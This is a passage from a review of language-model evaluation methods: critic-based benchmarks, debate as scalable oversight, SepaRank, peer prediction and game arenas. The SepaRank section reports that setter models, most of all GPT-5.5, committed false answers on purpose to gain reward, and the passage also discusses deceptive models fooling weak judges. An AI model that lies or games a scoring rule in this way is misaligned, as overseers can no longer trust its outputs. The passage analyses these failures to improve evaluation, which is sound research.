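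Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.98 and 1. With eight models, 0.98 means that the rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent models. All eight adjudicators reproduced the ranking of setters exactly.

But this result was almost guaranteed. The original panels had been unanimous on about 93% of the claims against solvers' answers, and each weak model had been on most of those panels. A weak model that repeated its earlier votes could change the result mainly on the 44 claims that had gone to people. Those claims make up 2.3% of the 1,897 attempts, too few to change the ranking of models that differed this much in ability.

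The unanimous votes don't show that weak models can judge claims well, because nearly all the claims were upheld. The panels upheld 566 and rejected ten, and the published totals imply that people upheld about 27 more and rejected about 15. An adjudicator that upheld every claim without reading it would have matched the final decision in about 96% of cases.

As an adjudicator, GPT-3.5 reproduced the ranking of solvers perfectly, while Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale each swapped one pair. This also suggests that the experiment was not sensitive to an adjudicator's ability, because otherwise the weakest model would probably not have done better than two of the strongest.

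The instructions also made the adjudicator's work easier by counting any concession the solver made during the argument as confirmation of the claim. A weak model can recognise a concession without following the mathematics. This works as long as solvers admit their mistakes, but a solver trying to win would have no reason to.

A better test would include many false claims that look convincing. Researchers could take answers they know are correct, have a strong model write the most persuasive criticism it can of each one, and measure how often weak adjudicators reject the criticism. The published run contained only about 25 rejected claims, which is too few to estimate that rate.

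### Do mistakes have short proofs?

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking works only if wrong answers have witnesses, which are pieces of evidence of the error that critics can find and adjudicators can check. Marro and colleagues call fields with suitable witnesses "witness-admitting" and accept that only some fields fully qualify. They believe mathematics and programming mostly do, and they warn against using the method for ethics, creative writing or policy analysis.

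Even in mathematics, some false statements have no short refutation. Suppose a solver claims that x⁵ + y⁵ = z⁵ has a solution in positive whole numbers. No counterexample can refute this, so the critic would need a substantial proof that no solution exists. Under the obscurity rule, the critic can instead point out that the solver hasn't given a solution, and the solver loses unless it can produce one.

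In other cases a short witness exists but nobody can find it. A solver might claim that a particular 617-digit number has no prime factor ending in 7. If the claim is false, a critic could disprove it with a single division by such a factor, but finding one might be far beyond any critic's ability. The critic can again demand a justification, but the solver might then supply a long argument with a subtle flaw, which the critic has to find instead.

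A long argument can also be unreliable even if no step is clearly wrong. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of being true, there is a 63% chance that at least one is false. A critic could fairly doubt the conclusion but couldn't say which step to reject. Researchers who study debate between AI systems worry about the related obfuscated-arguments problem, in which the judge can't readily evaluate a persuasive argument.

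The obscurity rule limits these problems, but it shifts the burden of proof to the solver, whose answer has to be both correct and easy enough to follow. If a highly capable system finds a correct proof that the adjudicators can't follow, the setter may win by claiming obscurity. A solver's rating therefore depends partly on how clearly it explains itself. Many users would want to reward clear explanations, but an evaluator worried about what a system can do might underestimate one that explains itself badly.

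Marro and colleagues looked for undetected mistakes among the surviving answers. If two answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs and found contradictions in 160 (4.23%). The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs of answers by the strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer mistakes will go undetected as models improve.

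Another explanation is that the strongest models made few mistakes on these questions. By GPT-5.4's estimate, the most accurate model answered 99% of them correctly. Two solvers that are nearly always right will rarely contradict each other, whether or not anyone would have caught their mistakes. The count also misses cases where two models give the same wrong answer. On questions the strongest models often get wrong, the share of surviving mistakes could be much higher.

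More encouragingly, GPT-5.4 also checked the critics' verdicts on answers and agreed with 88% to 96% of them, depending on the critic. The models' accuracy as solvers ranged from 16% to 99%, so even poor solvers were decent critics. This supports the idea that finding a mistake is easier than avoiding one, at least on questions of this difficulty. The mathematicians who confirmed the errors that language models had flagged in FrontierMath did similar checking on harder material.

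### Correct only until a better critic comes along

One objection is that whether an answer is accepted depends on who attacks it, since a weak critic can miss an error that a strong one catches. The published run made this dependence stronger than necessary. Every model could attack a setter's answer during the feasibility stage, but only the setter could attack each solver's answer. When GPT-3.5 had written the question, it alone decided whether to challenge GPT-5.2's solution.

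Marro and colleagues accept that what counts as correct in their system depends on the critics, the adjudicators and the budget, and call this "a feature rather than a bug". Unlike a conventional benchmark, their contest can keep the same questions and add stronger critics, who may find mistakes that earlier critics missed. The ratings can then be refitted to include the new results.

The reply works well for a long-running record of progress. If a critic in October refutes an answer that survived in February, the record improves. But the reply doesn't help someone who has to decide this week whether a new model is safe to release, and who needs to know how good its answers are now. It also depends on a stronger critic becoming available. For the most capable model, the best available critic may be another copy of itself, which is likely to miss the same errors.

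Rerunning the contest with better critics also won't make the questions harder. If the strongest models answer nearly every question in the pool correctly, those critics will have almost no errors to find, and someone will have to set harder questions.

### What experiments on debate add

The idea of having AI systems attack each other's answers before a weaker judge goes back to 2018, when Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems. Two systems argue before a human judge in a zero-sum game, each trying to expose weaknesses in the other's case. In an early experiment, debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify images. Irving and his colleagues wanted to use debate to train systems or oversee their work, whereas Marro and colleagues use the results of such contests to rank systems.

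Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed debates in which a judge with little computing power can, in principle, settle disputes between much more powerful systems. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the honest side needs only a feasible amount of computation, and the dishonest side gains nothing from having vastly more. This supports the hope that a weak judge is enough, but real language models may not argue as well as the debaters in the proof.

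Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in several studies from 2023 and 2024 were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

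Much of debate's advantage came from experiments in which only the debaters could see a text and the judge had to rely on what they quoted. The advantage shrank when the judge could also read the text. A setter-solver test is closer to this second case, because the adjudicator can see both the question and the answer and only has trouble evaluating them.

Elasky and colleagues studied this situation using programming problems and logic puzzles with known solutions, so they could tell whether a judge was right. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

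They measured judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct answers and wrong ones. A judge therefore can't score well by always giving the same verdict. An always-uphold adjudicator would match 96% of the decisions in Marro and colleagues' run but get a macro-F1 of only about 0.49 out of 1.

The table shows how much the critic improved each judge's score compared with consultancy. The solve rates are the shares of problems each model solved by itself.

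| Task | Proposer and critic (solve rate) | Judge (solve rate) | Gain in macro-F1, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

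The critic clearly helped three of the five judges. The differences for the other two were small and could easily be chance. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, so the prompt's wording also matters. In the three successful pairs, judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers, and they rejected correct answers about as often as before.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in the successful pairs but not in the others. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairs, judges did much less checking once a critic joined in. They summarised its disagreement as testimony instead of testing it. With only five pairs, this explanation is promising but not established.

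Both conditions matter for Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. Its rule that every claim needs a witness is meant to give adjudicators something they can check, but it can't ensure that they do. A panel that upholds nearly every claim might be checking the witnesses carefully or trusting the critics, and Marro and colleagues' results are consistent with both. An evaluator could find out which by first testing the adjudicators on problems with known answers, though adjudicators that check claims on easy problems may stop doing so on problems they can't follow.

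Judges may not need long arguments. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and left only the answer and one critique, the judges did just as well. Adjudication would then take less work, at least when the critic isn't trying to mislead anyone.

Other recent experiments suggest that the format should depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models tried to settle their disagreement step by step instead of each trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, while two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from a single pair of arguing models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. If the pattern holds, adversarial contests suit judges who can already follow the arguments, but evaluators will run out of those judges first.

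Weak models may also be a poor stand-in for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped human judges more than weak models. Human adjudicators might therefore do better than the experiments with GPT-3.5 suggest, but evaluators can't assume that a method that works for a weak model will work for a person, or the reverse. Results also varied between models. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

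How far these methods extend depends on the gap in ability between the judge and the systems being judged. In a 2025 study that Elasky and colleagues describe, Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight game at different gaps in Elo rating. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but every game's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

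## Can the judge be left out altogether?

Judges of every kind become less reliable as the systems they judge surpass them. *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes SepaRank, a contest with no judge, in which nobody decides whether a question is fair or which answer is correct. A setter asks several solvers a yes-or-no question and commits to a hidden answer. Each solver reports its probability that the committed answer is yes. The setter scores higher when the solvers' reports are further apart, and each solver scores higher when its report is closer to the committed answer.

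### How the scoring works

The setter's reward depends on the variance of the reports, which is their average squared distance from the mean. If four solvers report 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4²)/4, or 0.125. According to *measuring intelligence beyond human*, arxiviq's online summary of the paper, the rules multiply the variance by four so that the reward runs from 0 to 1. The setter's reward for these four reports would be 0.5.

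Each solver receives a penalty called the Brier loss. It is the squared difference between the solver's reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the setter committed to yes, the solver that reported 0.9 loses 0.01 and the one that reported 0.1 loses 0.81. Researchers often use this score to grade forecasts, as in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), where a model stated its chance of solving each of 100 mathematical conjectures before attempting them.

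The table shows what four solvers and a setter would get in different cases if the committed answer is yes.

| Solvers' reports | Variance | Setter's reward | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

A solver has no reason to sound more or less confident than it is. If the committed answer is yes with probability q, a solver that reports p expects to lose

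(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the solver does best by setting p equal to q. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

A setter gains nothing from a question that every solver finds easy or that leaves them all equally unsure. This scoring is meant to discourage trivial and impossible questions without a feasibility gate.

### Why a guessing game should earn nothing

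The gates and rewards in earlier designs failed to stop guessing games. In SepaRank, a guessing game must be a yes-or-no question, such as "Am I thinking of an odd number?" A solver with no information should report 0.5. If every solver does, the variance and the setter's reward are both zero, although each solver still loses 0.25. Han and colleagues use the same reasoning to discourage trapdoor tasks.

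The defence works only if solvers are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. More precisely, Han and colleagues assume that calibration does not get worse as ability rises. Sufficiently able solvers would then all give the same report on a question that doesn't depend on ability.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested calibration by asking 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scoring their stated confidence with the Brier score. Larger models and those with more time to reason were generally better calibrated, which supports the assumption. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a calibrated random guesser would have. The assumption therefore describes the general trend fairly well, but an evaluator can't rely on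 it when comparing two particular models.

A single overconfident solver is enough to let the setter gain from a guessing game. In the SepaRank experiment, GPT-4o-mini favoured the wrong side 40% of the time but stayed confident. Its average loss was 0.388, compared with 0.25 if it had always reported 0.5. A solver that is wrong 40% of the time and always 98% sure would do about as badly. If one such solver reports 0.98 on a guessing question and four others report 0.5, the setter gains about 0.15.

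Models are also poor at choosing at random. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models for a random whole number from −10 to 10. Claude 4.6 gave the same number every time, and most of the models that varied their answers favoured 3, 7, −3 and −7. A solver that knows the setter's habits could do better than 0.5 on "Am I thinking of an odd number?", so the question would separate solvers after all, by how well they know those habits.

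### The experiment

Han and colleagues ran SepaRank with 11 models from five companies. The models played ten games of 20 rounds in each of two versions. In every round, each model set one question for five solvers drawn from the other ten, which makes 2,200 questions per version if no model missed a turn. To save money, the researchers used the lowest reasoning setting available for each model and allowed no tools.

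In the program version, the setter writes a short Python program that returns 0 or 1 and commits to one of them. In the plain-language version, the setter can ask any yes-or-no question. One setter asked whether Windsor, Canada, lies south of Detroit, and another asked whether France shares a land border with Brazil. The answer to both is yes, though a careless solver might well say no.

After each round, the researchers expressed each model's reward as a setter and its loss as a solver as standard deviations above or below the average across all models, then took the mean of the two. A model's final score is the sum of these means over 20 rounds.

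According to arxiviq, GPT-5.5 won the program version with a score of 12.9, or about 0.65 standard deviations above the field per round. GPT-5.4 followed with 9.7 and Qwen 3.7-Max with 3.3, while GPT-4o-mini came last with −6.9. In the plain-language version, the top two were too close to separate, but the overall order was nearly the same (rank correlation 0.93). The order also broadly agrees with ordinary benchmarks.

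Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than expected. Han and colleagues suspect that the low reasoning settings were the cause, because both models improved in a later run that let them reason at length. Part of the published ranking may therefore reflect how well each model performs with limited reasoning.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the third-lowest loss as a solver in the program version but finished fifth overall, because its programs were too easy to follow. 92% of them had comments, and 70% explained the computation as it went along. Opus may have been unable to write a confusing program, or it may have written code as it usually does. We can't tell which from its score, because the models had only read about the reward and had not been trained on it.

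### Predicting the setter instead of finding the truth

SepaRank can do without a judge because it scores solvers on predicting the answer the setter committed to, even if that answer is false.

In the later run, a model playing as Erin asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". A solver that trusted Erin and reported a 0.99 probability of "yes" would have lost 0.98, almost the maximum. When Erin set another question, Qwen 3.7-Max remembered this, reasoned that her commitments were unpredictable, and reported 0.5, which guaranteed a loss of exactly 0.25.

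If every solver hedges like this, the setter earns nothing. But the setter can earn something if only some solvers distrust it. Suppose three solvers report 0.99 on "Does 2 + 2 equal 4?" and two report 0.5. The setter earns 0.23 for a question that all five can answer, whereas an honest setter whom everyone trusted would earn nothing for it.

In the program version, the researchers could run the code and compare its output with the commitment. 87% of commitments were true, and this share didn't change noticeably as the games went on. False commitments earned the setter 2.4 times as much as true ones. GPT-5.5, which won, also had the highest share of false commitments (41%, according to arxiviq).

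One of its programs used an obscure feature of Python. The language has a value called NaN, for "not a number", which isn't equal to itself. But if a program puts the same NaN object in two lists and compares them, Python treats the lists as equal, because it first checks whether the items are the same object. This is a good test of whether a solver knows the language. GPT-5.5 committed to the true answer in one game and the false answer in another, so knowing Python was not enough to predict which answer it would commit to.

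The figure of 2.4 probably overstates how much a setter gains by lying. Solvers report before they learn the commitment, so a false commitment can't raise the reward for its own question. It can only make solvers more suspicious later of that setter or of similar questions. Some false commitments may be honest mistakes, and a program that confuses its own setter is likely to divide the solvers too. If GPT-5.5 set 200 of the 2,200 programs and lied about 41% of them, it made more than a quarter of all false commitments. GPT-5.5 was a strong setter, so its questions might have earned more than average even with true commitments.

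Even so, nothing in SepaRank's rules discourages lying. In The Token Games, a setter gives away a point for a wrong sample solution, but in SepaRank a false commitment carries no penalty. It also improves the setter's position by causing its rivals extra losses, because the models' scores are relative and a setter never has to answer its own questions.

False commitments also make knowledge less valuable. Suppose a setter lies 41% of the time with no pattern. A solver that knows the truth does best by giving it a probability of only 0.59, which results in an average loss of 0.242. A solver that knows nothing and reports 0.5 loses 0.25. Knowing the answer therefore reduces the average loss by less than 0.01 per question.

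The effect was smaller across the whole program version, because most commitments were true. A solver that always worked out what the program returned and reported it with certainty would have lost about 0.13 per question, or 0.11 if it had reported 87% confidence instead. Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 0.095, so it apparently anticipated some of the false commitments or made the same mistakes as the setters, both of which the scoring rewards.

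In the program version, an evaluator can solve this problem by scoring solvers against what the code returns. This brings back a verifier, but one that is reliable and easy to run. No such remedy exists for plain-language questions whose answers nobody can check, which are where evaluators most need a method without a judge.

### Questions about the players

Han and colleagues don't require a question to be well defined. One setter, Erin, took advantage of this by asking whether exactly one of two statements was true. The first was that 2 + 2 = 5, and the second was that Erin had committed to the answer "no" on this question.

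The first statement is false, so the answer depends on the second. If Erin committed to no, the second statement is true and the correct answer is yes. If she committed to yes, the second statement is false and the correct answer is no. Either way, her commitment is wrong. A solver can't deduce which one she chose, however good it is at logic, so it has to guess from her past behaviour.

Another setter listed five of the players' names, including Judy's, and asked whether the solver's own name was on the list. The correct answer depends on the solver. If three of the five solvers are on the list and all five answer truthfully and with certainty, the setter earns 0.96 out of a possible 1, even though the question separates them by name, which has nothing to do with their ability.

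The theory behind SepaRank implies that this trick should stop working against able solvers, because they would ignore their own names and predict the commitment. GPT-5.5 did that in the later run. It noticed that Judy had answered such questions as they applied to herself. Her latest list didn't include her own name, so GPT-5.5 concluded that she had almost certainly committed to no. But the trick can work well until all the solvers work this out. Claude Opus 4.8, which solved programs well, overlooked that the answer changed with the player's name, according to arxiviq.

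Solvers also learned players' habits that had nothing to do with the question. A player called Dave repeatedly asked whether the current year was 2025 and committed to yes, as he had when he asked whether it was 2026. Kimi K2.7 inferred that Dave said yes to these questions whatever the truth was, so it reported 1.0.

In that run, solvers could see who had set each question. Hiding setters' names would make their habits harder to exploit, but might not be enough. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes methods that identify a language model from the sequences of numbers or symbols it produces on request. One was used to choose among 237 models and configurations from a single response. Its accuracy was below 70%, but random guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. Questions written in a model's own style may contain similar clues, though nobody has shown that solvers in SepaRank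 used them.

Setters can learn from the public record too. According to arxiviq, duplicates in the plain-language version rose from 3% of questions in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five. Once a question has divided one panel, any model can reuse it on the next. The copier earns the same kind of reward as the question's inventor, so a setter's score partly measures how well it picks questions to copy. A rule against repeats, like the one in SKATE, would remove the most obvious cases.

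### Bundling small questions into one

A setter can also turn a negligible difference between solvers into a large one by combining many questions into one. Suppose one solver gives each of 40 independent claims a probability of 0.99, and another gives each 0.95. A question about one claim would give the setter a reward of 0.04², or 0.0016. If the setter asks whether all 40 claims are true, the first solver should report 0.99⁴⁰, which is 0.67, and the second 0.95⁴⁰, which is 0.13. The reward rises to 0.29, more than 180 times as much. Adding many more claims would lower it again, because both reports would approach zero.

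Han and colleagues recognise that this is possible but did not see any model do it. They also argue that bundling may be a legitimate way to write a harder question, since getting every part right can take more knowledge, reasoning or computation. Long arithmetic problems are harder in this way, and a solver that makes fewer errors per step deserves credit.

The argument is weaker when the solvers differ only in how confident they say they are. In the example, both might be right about 97% of the claims, with one slightly overconfident and the other slightly underconfident. The bundle would then make a small difference in calibration look like a large gap in ability. The output limits also matter, because setters could use up to 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to write a question, while solvers had 8,192 to answer it. A long enough bundle would mostly test whether a solver could finish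 within that limit.

### Is reading an opponent part of intelligence?

Han and colleagues answer some of these objections more generally by arguing that a setter has to understand other agents' abilities and intentions to tell those agents apart. They consider this understanding, which psychologists call theory of mind, to be part of intelligence. On this view, GPT-5.5 showed real ability when it worked out how Judy chose her answers.

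This is a reasonable position if the aim is to measure general ability in a competitive setting. Someone worried about deceptive AI systems might find the setters' false commitments more informative than their Python code. But an evaluator can't tell from a model's total SepaRank score whether it has become better at mathematics, because the score could also rise through better predictions of what other models will do or more effective lying. Publishing the setter and solver results separately helps only a little, because a solver's loss depends on both its knowledge of the subject and its knowledge of the setter.

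A setter can also earn a high reward without separating the best models. If a panel has three strong solvers and two weak ones, a question that only the weak ones get wrong earns up to 0.96. A question that divides the strong solvers may be much harder to write and can't earn much more.

Han and colleagues propose choosing solvers with unequal probabilities. A model's probability would rise when it scored well and fall when it scored badly, so strong models would gradually fill the panels. According to arxiviq, the experiment already did this, with the probabilities changing every five rounds and a small fixed share keeping any model from disappearing completely.

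Reweighting gives setters a better reason to look for questions that divide the strongest models. However, the weights come from the same scores that models can raise with false commitments and copied questions, so a model that does this also gains influence over which questions earn points. A pool of 11 models also may not contain five of similar strength to fill a panel.

Han and colleagues also suggest a version in which two setters each question the same group of solvers. The setter whose question produces the wider spread wins the round, and both receive an Elo-style update. The evaluator could then add a new model without running the whole contest again.

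### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Economists who study crowdsourcing have long faced the same problem of rewarding honest answers that nobody can check. Their solution, peer prediction, scores each answer by how well it helps predict other people's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models.

Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant (the target) is to have given its particular answer. It then sees a second participant's answer (the source) and estimates the probability again. The source's score is

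log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.4 to 0.7, the source earns log(0.7/0.4), or about 0.56. If it lowers the estimate to 0.2, the source loses 0.69. If the estimate doesn't change, the source earns nothing. Every participant takes each role in turn, and the expert has its own reward for accurate probabilities.

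Qiu and colleagues show that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how their answers are related, no model can raise its expected score by lying while the others are honest. No other stable arrangement gives any model a higher expected score than it gets when all of them are honest. The models' beliefs will differ in practice, but the researchers proved that an approximate version of the result holds if the pool of models is large and their beliefs are drawn from the same population.

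The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores. In experiments with models of up to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the method worked even when the expert scored models more than 100 times its size. Models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

SepaRank has no comparable guarantee that setters do best by being honest, and its most successful setter was the least honest. But peer prediction rewards models for reporting what they believe, which may be false. If 18 models share a misconception, each one's answer helps predict the others'. If only one other model has the right answer, it can still score well in principle, because an expert might infer from that answer which mistake the rest would make. A weak expert may not be able to infer this.

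Peer prediction also has no setter. Qiu and colleagues supplied questions from 85 subject areas, so an evaluator using their method would still have to find questions hard enough to separate the most capable systems.

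## What do games with fixed rules measure in language models?

With peer prediction, the evaluator still has to find questions that are hard enough. A game with fixed rules does not need such questions, because the difficulty comes from the opponent, and it has no answer key that could leak into a model's training data. Three large programmes, ZeroSumEval, Kaggle Game Arena and CodeClash, use games to compare language models. But a model can lose for reasons that have little to do with strategy, such as a badly formatted move, and people disagree about whether skill at a game is evidence of any other ability.

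### Models play better than they invent

Khan, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSUMEVAL*, entered 13 language models in seven games and ran more than 7,000 matches:

- **Chess**, **poker** and **Liar's Dice**, a bluffing game.
- **Debate**, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question.
- **Gandalf**, in which one model tries to talk another into revealing a password.
- **MathQuiz**, in which one model writes a mathematics problem for another.
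- **PyJail**, in which one model writes a restricted Python program that guards a secret, and the other tries to get the secret out.

Debate lacks the main advantage of a game because two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score it as a jury. GPT-4o also competed.

MathQuiz and PyJail are setter-solver tests that, unusually, require the setter to solve its own problem before the solver sees it. In one round of MathQuiz, the controlling program picked the number 439 at random and told the setter, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a question with that answer. Claude asked for the smallest prime above 400 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 6 and 5 when divided by 7. The program then hid the number and had Claude solve its own question. Claude answered 439, so the question went to the solver, Llama 3.1 405B, which failed to solve it.

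This gate is stricter than the one in The Token Games, where a setter can start from an answer and build the puzzle around it. It excludes trapdoor tasks because the setter must solve the task without the secret used to build it. But passing the gate shows only that the setter can reach the chosen number. If the setter makes the same mistake when writing the question and when solving it, a question with a wrong answer passes the gate, and a solver that answers correctly loses.

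Most models could play valid chess and poker, but they were poor setters. Solvers answered incorrectly in fewer than 10% of MathQuiz games. In PyJail, setters broke into their own programs less than 2% of the time, so almost none of their challenges counted. Henniger and Poesia later found the same pattern with stronger models.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tied for first place overall. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which reasons at length before answering, surprised the researchers by coming last. It was one of the few models with any success at extracting passwords in Gandalf. A total score over seven games can't show whether a low-scoring model plays badly or has trouble returning valid moves.

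A chess rating also partly reflects how well the prompt suits the model. When Khan and colleagues told models to reason step by step, some got better at chess and others got worse. The same instruction made no significant difference in MathQuiz.

### Losing by an illegal move

In one of ZeroSumEval's chess games, a DeepSeek model attacked Llama 3.3 70B's king and rook with a single knight. Llama then lost because it couldn't produce a legal reply. DeepSeek's win therefore reflects both its own good move and Llama's failure to follow the rules. Some models in the experiment could keep a game going for 50 moves, while others couldn't find a valid move after the tenth.

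The harness, the software that connects a model to the game, determines how much these failures affect the result. ZeroSumEval allows five attempts at each chess move. Alyahya, Khan and colleagues (2025) explain in a companion paper, also titled *ZEROSUMEVAL*, that retries keep occasional slips from influencing the result too much.

The number of retries allowed per move can greatly affect whether a model gets through a game. Suppose each move a model proposes has an independent one-in-five chance of being illegal. Its chance of getting through 40 moves is about one in 7,500 with one attempt per move and 94% with four. Real errors are probably less independent, because a model that has misread the board may misread it again.

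Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, launched Kaggle Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess exhibition between eight models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the models could not use a chess engine or any other tool and received no list of legal moves. The arena allows four attempts at a legal move. The Spectator called the play "woeful" but noted that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification.

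*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger chess contest between 11 models, in which each pair played 40 games. On every turn, the harness gives a model the position and the moves so far. If the move is illegal, the harness prompts it to try again without an explanation. After four failures, the model loses the game.

The two best players, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 always needed more than five and often more than ten. These counts include badly formatted moves as well as illegal ones, but formatting is unlikely to be the main cause. A model that couldn't write the notation correctly would fail from the first move, whereas in games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half. A common error was to leave the king in check. The weaker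 models seem to stop tracking the position correctly once they leave familiar openings.

Illegal moves may therefore explain part of the gap between the best and worst players, but they don't explain the gaps at the top. GPT-5.2 usually needed less than one retry per game and still finished 392 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. By the chess program Stockfish's estimates, the models had about equal chances of winning in the opening, and the stronger models pulled ahead in the middle of the game, where they chose better moves.

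Memorised openings don't explain the ranking either. When the models chose their own openings, they all favoured the Sicilian Defence. The researchers therefore ran a second contest in which every game began from one of 20 popular openings, and the ranking hardly changed.

### The best chess player loses at poker

Game Arena added poker and Werewolf in February 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). The table gives the results that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published in September for ten models available in February. The chess scale sets the lowest-rated model to zero. The poker figures are winnings per 100 hands, measured in big blinds. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.

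| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings | Place in Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | −15.2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,297 | +5.5 | 2 |
| o3 | 1,009 | +29.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | – |

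Luck matters far more in poker than in chess, so each pair played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000. The researchers dealt every sequence of 100 hands twice, with the players swapping seats and cards the second time, so that neither could benefit from better cards overall. Both players' cards became visible after each hand, and each model could read the record of all earlier hands in the sequence, which gave it a chance to work out how its opponent played.

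GPT-5.2 won most of its matches against every opponent. GPT-5 mini did worse than a player that folds every hand, which would lose at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands. It bet too often, on 98% of its hands when it was first to act. Gemini 3 Pro bet on only 53% of its hands in that position, and it folded 44% of the time when it held the big blind and its opponent raised, which poker players regard as far too cautious in a two-player game.

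Average winnings also depend on who else is in the contest. Grok 4 won most of its matches against only three of its nine opponents, but it still came third, partly because it beat those three by large margins. For example, it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini.

The poker prompt, which professional players helped to write, also advises models to play a theoretically optimal strategy unless they spot a weakness in the opponent. The contest therefore measures how well a model applies that advice, whereas a model without such a prompt might reasonably play to protect its chips. Winnings alone also can't show how much a model learned about its opponent. Comparing the first and last hands of each sequence would test that better.

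In Werewolf, eight players talk and vote to eliminate one another. Two are secretly werewolves, who win once they make up half of the remaining players. The villagers win by voting out both werewolves. One villager, the seer, can learn a player's role each night, and another, the doctor, can protect a player from the werewolves. The models played 31,472 games, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rated them with a version of Liu and colleagues' equilibrium method that uses roles in place of prompts.

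A game's rules are fixed during play, but its designers have to choose them first. Under the standard Werewolf rules, the villagers won 73% of test games, because the seer could reveal itself immediately and the doctor could protect it every night. The designers changed four rules, which lowered the villagers' win rate to 57%. They tuned the rules using games in which Gemini 3 Pro controlled all eight players, and Gemini 3 Pro later came first. The changes may not have helped it, but it would be better to balance the rules with a model that isn't competing.

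It is also unclear how much Werewolf tests a model's ability to read other players. Kelly credits the two Gemini models with noticing when a player's votes contradict its public statements. But the models' measured accuracy at identifying other players was about 0.65 for all of them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that models often vote with the group to avoid revealing what they know, so votes don't reliably show what a model has worked out.

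### Writing a program that plays

In CodeClash, models write programs that play for them. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *CodeClash*, had eight models compete in six games, which they call arenas:

- **BattleSnake**, in which snakes try to survive on a grid.
- **Core War**, in which programs fight over a simulated computer's memory.
- **Halite** and **RobotRumble**, in which each program commands many units on a grid.
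- **Poker**, again Texas Hold'em.
- **RoboCode**, a battle between tanks.

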